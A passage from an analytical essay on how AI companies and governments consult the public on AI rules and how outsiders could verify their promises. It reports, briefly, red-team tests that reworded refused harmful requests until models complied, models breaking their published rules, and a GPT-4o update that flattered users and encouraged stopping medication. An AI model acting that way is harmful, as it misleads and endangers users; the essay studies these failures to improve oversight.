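The refusal is defensible. In one of the specification's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other side but may not tailor them to him, because someone who wanted to manipulate men like him could pose as one. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had no particular reason to think about a campaign that sends the same request a million times.

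OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they meant. It could have explained the danger behind the ban on tailored persuasion and asked them again. Because it didn't, nobody knows how many would have accepted the ban after hearing the reason for it.

The survey was at L1. To reach L2, OpenAI would have had to publish its grounds for refusal before running the survey, and then adopt by default every answer those grounds didn't rule out. It could have said, for example, that it would reject any rule likely to help mass manipulation. The request for tailored political content would probably still have failed, but participants would have known that OpenAI hadn't invented the reason after seeing an answer it disliked.

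### What happened after the survey

OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of its specification, which it published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute "several other improvements" in that version to the survey. The October version contains the clearer wording on political content. It also addresses one of the other gaps with an apparently new kind of example. In it, a user asks for a paragraph against conversion therapy and the model writes it, with a note that the model may criticise pseudoscientific practices.

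It is unclear whether OpenAI added that example because of the survey, since the specification doesn't identify which lines came from the public. The company already publishes a list of changes with each version, so it could easily label those lines.

OpenAI's notes on three later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, don't mention another round of public input or any decision to lift the ban on erotica. The updates covered topics such as delusions, emotional reliance on chatbots and the treatment of teenagers.

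In a follow-up published in January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, to test whether criteria from the first group could predict how people would rank new answers. The criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the group's overall order about 75% of the time. This makes them useful for measuring how a model's answers differ from what a group wants, but Hitzig and colleagues didn't ask anyone about the specification itself.

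Hitzig and colleagues also published a condensed list of the criteria, with up to four popular and mutually compatible ones for each request. For the manager's request, the condensed list omitted both the moral objection and the neutral tone. A developer that trained a model on this list would not learn that people had disagreed. They warn that the condensed list often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they also released the full list.

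OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes who now changes the rules. Any employee can propose an amendment, and dozens have written parts of the text. Staff from a range of teams approve the final version, and nobody outside the company has a vote. The company still says it is investing in collective alignment, its name for work such as the survey, but it treats public feedback as one source of ideas among several.

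### Anthropic's public constitution

Two years before OpenAI's survey, Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had written, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) explains how they did it.

They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

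The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic was already using for its model Claude. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought training couldn't achieve from the collected statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Some AI agents can now send emails, so that reason no longer applies to them. Developers that reject ideas as technically impossible should keep a list of them and review it later.

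Polis divided the participants into two groups, and Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by their bridging score. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that they could compare the two fairly. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723, roughly what a statement would get if 85% of each group agreed with it. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, fewer of the public's ideas would have qualified, even with the same votes.

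Anthropic reported in 2023 that the public's constitution and its own shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less bias on tests covering nine social characteristics and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. These results countered the reasonable worry that rules written by the public would make a model worse. They don't show that the public's model followed its rules more closely, because the researchers couldn't measure that directly.

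The effect on Anthropic's products was small. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one clause from the public's constitution to train a released model. The clause encouraged respect for disability rights, and Anthropic added it to the constitution for Claude 3 in March 2024. Ovadya and colleagues consider the project arguably an example of L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the results.

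In January 2026, Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its rules. The company says its staff wrote it with comments from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy, psychology and theology, and from earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic did not report a survey or panel of the public. Asking experts for comments doesn't count as a democratic process on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, so on this evidence the constitution was at L0, one level below the 2023 experiment.

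A practical reason for the change is that a long document whose parts depend on each other is harder to vote on than a list of one-line principles. Anthropic could still have asked a panel about particular choices, such as how far Claude should go in challenging a user's opinions, and then written the text to fit the answers.

### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta has preferred discussion to voting on statements. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum on AI chatbots. In a Stanford forum, participants read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and answer the same questionnaire before and after.

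Most participants in each country thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Most would also accept chatbots that behaved like humans, as long as users knew about that too.

About a year later, Meta gave its chatbot a memory for details from users' conversations. The participants had wanted this, but that isn't good evidence that they influenced Meta. A company that sells personalised advertising would probably have added a memory anyway, and OpenAI had already given one to ChatGPT. Better evidence would be a feature that Meta wanted but dropped because the forum opposed it. Ovadya and colleagues put the forums at L1 because they are meant to be representative but only inform Meta's decisions.

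Stanford has since organised a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to choose questions that suit it, but may also make it less clear which company should act on the answers.

### Canada's thirty days

In October 2025, while preparing a new national AI strategy, Canada's government gave the public 30 days to answer a questionnaire and an expert group the same amount of time to make recommendations. More than 11,000 people took part. CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) reports that only 3 of the 26 questions were about safety and public trust. The rest covered subjects such as research, talent, faster adoption and the growth of Canadian AI companies.

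Polls suggest that Canadians would have divided the questions differently. In August 2025 the polling firm Leger found that 85% wanted governments to regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. In November Alex Kohut of North Poll Strategies asked 1,687 people what the minister for AI should prioritise.

| Possible priority | Share who called it the top priority or a very high one |
|---|---|
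| Laws to ensure that people use new AI ethically and safely | 60% |
| Using AI to make government more efficient | 34% |
| Attracting investment in AI research | 28% |
| Removing regulation to help Canadian companies compete | 24% |

Kohut's online poll did not use a random sample, but the gap between the first priority and the others is large. People could still have raised this concern in the questionnaire, since some of its questions were open-ended. Kohut thought the length and number of the questions would have made many people give up, leaving mainly those who could answer during office hours because they worked in the industry. Some people may also have used AI to write their answers, which the government then sorted with AI.

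More than 160 people and organisations, including academics, lawyers and civil liberties groups, signed an open letter rejecting the process. Some critics then launched a "people's consultation", which accepted submissions from 21 January to 15 March 2026. It suggested questions, such as how AI had affected people's lives, but let respondents write about anything. The minister's office replied that the questionnaire was only one channel, alongside round tables and discussions with researchers, unions and campaign groups.

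The government's consultation could directly inform the strategy but concentrated on subjects the government had chosen. The people's consultation let participants choose the subjects but had no authority over the strategy. Both were open to anyone, so neither could show what most Canadians thought. A random panel free to choose its own subjects would have avoided both this problem and the focus on government-chosen subjects.

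The strategy had not yet appeared when the people's consultation opened. Measures to speed up AI adoption would be poor evidence that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government had listened, because it had already moved its policy in that direction. A binding safety law would be better evidence, especially if ministers explained which responses had persuaded them.

### The United Nations and the European Union

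The UN consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups from January 2026, before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. It received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries get the skills and infrastructure that AI requires) first. Most other groups put safety first.

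Safety and capacity-building are both understandable priorities. A government whose country has few data centres and engineers may worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about dangerous models made elsewhere. Which priority comes first could depend on how the UN combines the answers. Counting groups equally would put safety first, but in the General Assembly, where only governments vote, capacity-building could come first even if every other group disagreed.

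More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, which IT-Online describes as an area of consensus. They made up only about a third of all submissions, though many of the others may not have mentioned the subject. The General Assembly had already planned a second session in New York for 2027, so the fact that the dialogue is continuing doesn't show that the UN acted on these requests.

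On a strict reading, the UN's call for submissions and Canada's questionnaire both fell short of L1, although they informed officials. Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process as one that treats participants as equals at an essential stage, for example by giving each an equal vote or an equal chance of selection. An open call gives participants neither, and it favours organisations that employ people to write submissions.

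The European Commission's panel on democratic resilience clearly reached L1. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months, and The Brussels Times reports that they produced 23 recommendations. AI was only one of their subjects, along with social media, media literacy, inequality and preparation for crises. Among other things, they recommended making political decisions more transparent and online spaces safer.

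The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work. It could truthfully say this whether it adopted all 23 or none. A more useful commitment would be to publish, within a year, a list of which recommendations it had accepted, changed or rejected, and why. That would still be L1, but citizens could see what they had achieved in their three months.

### Nobody asked whether to release a system

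Participants in several of these exercises could add their own ideas. Americans wrote principles for Anthropic's experiment, and the European panel wrote its own recommendations. But the organisers chose the general subject, and none asked participants whether a particular AI system should be deployed.

The organisers also kept the power to refuse the answers, which is less troubling when voters can remove them.

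Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has large effects on outsiders who can't easily avoid them. They give the example of the safety standards a powerful model must meet before release. But the companies asked mainly about tone, political content and privacy, where users can often change a setting or choose another product.

Companies have reasons not to put a model's release to a vote. Test results can contain details that would help attackers, and a panel that needs three months would delay every model. A company could avoid most of these problems by asking, before a model exists, what standard it should meet for release. Participants would need more preparation than OpenAI's survey provided, since they would have to weigh the danger of a release against the drawbacks of delay.

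Suppose a panel decides that a model with strong hacking abilities may go on general sale only if two outside teams have tried and failed to get around its safeguards. One team gets around them, but the company still wants to sell the model. At L1, the company could release it despite the panel's decision. At L2, it would have to wait or veto the decision on a ground it had named before the panel met, such as an ongoing attack that the model could help stop.

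## How outsiders could check that the promise is kept

A company that accepted such a panel's decision could still pick two friendly teams to attack its safeguards, or it could falsely announce that the safeguards had held, and the public would know only what the company told it.

An organisation is transparent when it publishes what it promised, decided and did. Verification requires someone else to check that this information is true and that the organisation kept its promise. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. According to Salvaggio, the team received 1% to 2%, on ageing hardware, before Altman oversaw its dissolution. The promise was public and contained a number, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it because they had no accounts of the company's computing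 power.

To verify a promise to put people first, outsiders would need to check six things:

- whether the organisation made a specific commitment to named people
- whom it asked
- how it combined their answers
- how it replied to each recommendation
- whether its systems follow the resulting rules
- what happened to people after release

The promise is kept only if all of these checks pass. For example, a panel could be well run but have no effect because the model doesn't follow the panel's rules, or the model could perfectly follow rules that the company wrote alone.

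### A commitment that someone could break

Nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise to "listen to families". A version that outsiders could check might read: "By 1 June 2027, 200 parents and 200 teenagers, chosen by lot in four named countries, will recommend rules for how our chatbot treats users under 18. We will publish a reply to each recommendation within 60 days." Journalists could check the dates, and the families would know the promise was meant for them.

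Even specific commitments can be hard to check if they concern a company's intentions. OpenAI says its model specification commits it to optimising ChatGPT's answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. If people began spending twice as long on ChatGPT, an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI had aimed for that or had simply made the answers more useful. An auditor would need to see which measurements staff used to choose between versions of the model.

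### Who was asked, and how their answers became a result

A useful record shows how many people the organisers invited, how many accepted, how the participants compared with the population, and who dropped out. Camden Council published much of this for its care panel. Letting the public watch the lottery protects the final draw, but someone still has to check the invitations.

Organisers usually can't publish participants' names, but they can let an auditor contact some participants in confidence. If a company had invented 10% of its participants, an auditor who picked 30 at random to contact would have a 96% chance of picking at least one fake.

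A company could also hold several genuine panels and publish only the result it liked. A panel of 41, as in the earlier example, has about a 10% chance of contradicting a 60% majority of the public. If a company wanted the minority's answer and secretly held ten panels, it would have about a 65% chance of getting that answer at least once. Announcing each panel before it meets, as medical researchers register trials, would make unfavourable results harder to hide.

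If organisers publish the anonymous votes and the formula, anyone can recalculate the result. This works well for a bridging score but less well when a language model sorts thousands of written answers, because a second run may sort them differently. In that case, organisers should also publish the model's version and instructions, and let outsiders sort a few hundred answers by hand for comparison.

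The easiest way to manipulate this step is to choose the rule after seeing the votes. In the earlier hospital example, the same opinions could justify installing the AI system or rejecting it, depending on the rule. Organisers can also delete inconvenient statements by calling them duplicates or technically impossible. To prevent both, they should name the rule before anyone votes and publish the deleted statements with reasons.

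### A reply to each recommendation

Some governments already have to explain how they respond to public input. American federal agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed regulation, and a court can overturn the regulation if they don't. When a European citizens' initiative gathers a million valid signatures, the European Commission has six months to say what it will do and why. AI companies generally have no such duty, although OpenAI sorted the proposals from its 2025 survey into adopted, deferred and refused.

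A company can make its replies look more responsive by accepting recommendations it had already planned to carry out. An independent body could check for this if the company gave it a dated copy of its plans before the consultation. A company can also avoid an awkward recommendation by replying to a broad theme, such as "safety", instead of to the recommendation itself. Participants are well placed to notice this because they know what they meant. Bringing 20 of them back for an evening to grade the replies would cost little.

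### Testing models against their developers' rules

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan warns that a developer might respond to public input by changing its model specification but not its model. To detect this, researchers turn each published rule into test requests, collect the model's answers, and have a judge decide whether each answer follows the rule. The judge is usually another language model, because people would take too long to read thousands of answers.

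Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 requests, 20 for each of 118 statements in rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main comparison, each model from these three developers judged its own answers against its developer's rules. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a model should at least be able to pass that test.

OpenAI published its own test in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test has 596 requests that cover 225 clauses of the company's specification. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

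Rhodes and Singer (2026) put more pressure on the models in *BMMS*, a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI. They tested each rule with a direct request, a request within a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial request. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge. Their comparison with GPT-5.5 used only the direct and adversarial requests. The table shows their results for "hard constraints", the most firmly worded obligations in a specification.

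| Test | Models and rules | Share of answers that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Anthropic's models, Anthropic's rules | 82% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenAI's models, OpenAI's rules | 76% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Google's models, Google's rules | 64% |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-4o, OpenAI's rules | 72% |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's rules | 89% |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's rules | 87% |
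| Rhodes and Singer | GPT-4o, OpenAI's hard constraints | 59% |
| Rhodes and Singer | GPT-5.5, OpenAI's hard constraints | 68% |
| Rhodes and Singer | Two Claude models, OpenAI's hard constraints | 77% and 78% |

The two sets of figures for OpenAI's recent models are compatible. Guo and Wolfe used everyday requests and say that their absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously", while half of Rhodes and Singer's requests in this comparison were adversarial. It is still striking that Claude models followed OpenAI's firmest rules more often than GPT-5.5 did. The judge was also a Claude model, but Rhodes and Singer had Google and OpenAI models rescore a sample of the study's answers and found very little sign of favouritism. GPT-5 Thinking, which graded OpenAI's own test, also got the top score on it. That result may be accurate, but someone outside the company should repeat the grading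 with a different judge.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. When Rhodes and Singer changed the judge, GPT-4o's rate of breaking hard constraints ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Counting rules instead of tests also changes the result. Across all four kinds of request, GPT-4o failed 36% of the individual tests but broke 71% of the rules at least once. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Models usually obey those rules best, so leaving them out probably makes the models look worse than they are.

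Google's 64% is especially hard to interpret because it comes from rules written in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan says it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

Sometimes the rules are the problem. OpenAI's specification told models to give only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges in Ahmed and colleagues' study marked models down for explaining how to do CPR. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs. A model can't both follow that instruction and be honest about the uncertainty.

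Zhang and colleagues then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Where the models' answers differed most, all five failed in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where their answers were most alike. If five models give very different answers and none is acceptable, the rules may well conflict. The three AI judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and their agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed partly because they interpreted the rules differently.

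A specification can also deliberately leave room for judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) acknowledges that clear rules offer more transparency up front than cultivating a model's judgement does. An outsider can easily test whether a model follows a ban on certain content, but two reasonable judges may disagree about whether it balanced honesty and kindness well.

Developers also publish safety claims in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) found 56 such claims across three areas of safety in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test only 29 of them by sending the model requests, and a standard set of safety tests covered only 17 of those 29. Most of the other 27 claims concerned internal safeguards or test procedures that outsiders can't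 reproduce.

Moshood and colleagues reworded harmful requests that the models had refused and looked for cases where the models now complied. Automated judges flagged 312 cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19, so the automated count overstated the failures sixteenfold. The confirmed failures were rare, but they still contradicted six of the nine claims that this kind of test could disprove.

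A developer could cheat by training a model on the published test questions, so outsiders have good reason to keep some questions secret. The developer could also give researchers one model to test and the public another. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies showing that providers may serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it. Chan suggests hardware that produces signed proof of which standing instructions a model is running on. That would help against unauthorised changes, such as the one that led xAI's chatbot Grok to make antisemitic comments in July 2025, but it wouldn't show whether the instructions were good.

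### Turning complaints into evidence

Tests before release also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users began posting examples of ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that this informal reporting worked because the failure was widespread and easy to share. People would be much less likely to notice an error that affected only dialysis patients.

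Aggregated individual reporting is a formal way to find such patterns. People affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action, such as an investigation or the withdrawal of an update. American health agencies already do this for vaccines. If reports of a side effect exceed its normal rate, the agencies investigate, as they did with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.

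Suppose a bank uses AI to assess 10,000 loan applications, 500 of them from farmers, and 200 applicants report an unfair refusal. If farmers were no more likely to complain than anyone else, about 10 of the reports would come from them. If 30 come from farmers instead, the chance of getting that many by luck is less than one in a million. No individual farmer could have discovered this, because each knows only about her own refusal.

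The pattern doesn't prove discrimination. If farmers were three times as likely as other applicants to complain about the same treatment, about 27 reports from them would be normal. The administrator would have to compare the reports with the bank's records. It would also need a stricter threshold than the usual 5% level, because checking 100 groups at that level would produce about five false alarms even if the bank treated everyone fairly.

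Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Public incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, which makes it hard to identify a pattern in any one of them. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run a reporting system. A developer could act fastest, but it could also hide complaints. An outside body would be more independent, but it would need the developer's data and protection against fake reports from the developer's rivals.

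Complaints also can't show whether a system does more good than harm. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and few people report that a form took less time than it did last year. A benefits agency could measure the overall effect by introducing its AI system in half of its offices, chosen at random, and comparing their wrongful refusals and waiting times with those in the other half. If it published the figures separately for disabled claimants and other groups, outsiders could see whether the people it had promised to help were better off.

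### What transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their use after release. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

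Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and how this affects the economy. Outsiders need these facts to check a promise to benefit people. Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the transparency index partly measures the effort put into reporting. It doesn't measure whether the disclosures are true, and a company could score well without consulting the public.

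"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the safety commitments they had made to the Biden administration since 2023. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, which is some evidence against the view that its promises are worthless. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. The researchers could use only public information, so they would have given a low score to a company with excellent but secret security, and could have given a high score to one that lied about its security.

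### Who can demand a check

By October 2026, outsiders had several ways to check AI companies, some voluntary and others backed by law. Most dealt with safety.

| Check | What it involves | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access for evaluators, pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees | Nobody can compel the companies to keep the pledge |
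| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody, because the accord is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers document their models, and those with the most powerful ones also assess serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission, which can demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
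| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | The state attorney general |
| Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | Employers tell workers and applicants when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions, and may not use it in ways that discriminate | The state's human rights department, after a complaint |

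None of these requires a developer to ask the public anything, or to show that it considered the answers. The two voluntary arrangements, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the laws in California and New York could all work as intended even if a company's engineers wrote every rule themselves. The Illinois law requires notice to the people affected but gives them no say. The EU will also require employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI systems on them, but it has postponed this duty to December 2027.

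The EU receives some useful evidence about models' behaviour. According to Chan, the EU's code of practice asks developers to submit their model specifications to its AI Office. Developers may also have to document how well their models follow the parts that relate to serious risks, such as manipulation. They probably don't have to do this for the other parts, which cover most of the questions about tone and political content that OpenAI put to the public.

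California's law requires a company to follow its own published safety framework and bars materially false statements about whether it has. Chan suggests that such a framework could describe how public input shapes the company's rules. If a company chose to include a promise to consult a panel before setting its standards for dangerous abilities, the attorney general could arguably enforce that promise, though lawmakers may not have intended this use of the law.

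### OpenAI's paper and OpenAI's record

OpenAI's April 2026 paper fails most of the six checks, partly because it offers ideas for discussion instead of promises.

| What an outsider would check | What OpenAI has made public |
|---|---|
| A specific commitment to named people | Twenty ideas, some for "everyone" and others for "every citizen" |
| Whom it asked | More than 400 responses, with no breakdown of who sent them |
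| How it combined their answers | No data or method in the notice that closed the inbox |
| How it replied | No reply to individual suggestions in that notice |
| Whether its systems follow the resulting rules | Tests of its existing model specification, published before the paper |
| Effects on people | Nothing to measure until someone adopts one of the ideas |

Only Congress could create a national wealth fund, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the lack of results from one. But the company does control public input to its own models. Salvaggio says OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow" but instead asks governments to make the industry do it. OpenAI has consulted people before, so it could, without waiting for a law, announce a panel with a date, a subject and a promise to reply. The grants it offered are also easy to check if it names the recipients and they confirm what they received.

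Critics have compared the paper with OpenAI's lobbying. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and report incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI's paper now proposes audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI. Nemitz adds that, according to two campaign groups, OpenAI and other large companies helped weaken the EU's code of practice. Nemitz considers the paper's promises largely unenforceable.

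OpenAI gave its reasons in August 2024, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon said the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise any particular provision, and that leaving the state wouldn't exempt a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business there. Salvaggio accepts that OpenAI may have objected to state regulation or to the details more than to the goals. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, which fits that explanation.

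Opposing one bill doesn't prove that a company opposes audits. But unless outsiders know which kind of audit OpenAI would accept, they can't tell whether it has changed its position or only its wording. They could check by recording the company's position on every bill that contains one of its twenty ideas. If OpenAI supported audits in general but opposed each bill that required them, the critics would have a much stronger case.

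Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* is friendlier. Searchlight sees a financial motive behind OpenAI's paper but finds many of its ideas sound, and wants lawmakers to hold the company to them. For example, the paper endorses an idea for financing the electricity grid that Searchlight also supports, and Searchlight says Congress shouldn't forget this. Even an insincere public endorsement is useful, because a legislator can read it back to the company at a hearing.

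### Secrets, paid auditors and rewritten promises

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Chan notes that a list of the signals a safety filter uses could help attackers avoid it, and that details of training are commercially valuable. But companies can also abuse confidentiality. OpenAI's paper says data centres should "pay their own way" on energy, but Nemitz describes how Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, helped to win a secrecy clause in EU law for figures on individual data centres. In the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google submitted blank forms or no data, citing confidentiality. A regulator or auditor could review the material in confidence and publish only its conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

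An honest audit is harder to get when the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own pollution auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than a chatbot's behavior, so AI auditors probably have more room to please their clients. AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let a regulator assign the evaluators.

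Checking can also lead companies to promise less. Chan warns that pressure to show good results could make developers write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. A 98% score on easy rules may be less valuable to the public than 85% on demanding ones, so auditors should report what developers have removed from the rules as well as how well the model follows the rest.

A company can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI publishes successive versions of its model specification in an online archive, so anyone can see what has changed, though this doesn't prevent the company from breaking a promise. A company that wanted people to rely on its promise could put it in a contract with them, as Politico did with its journalists,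 or agree to give a year's notice before weakening it.
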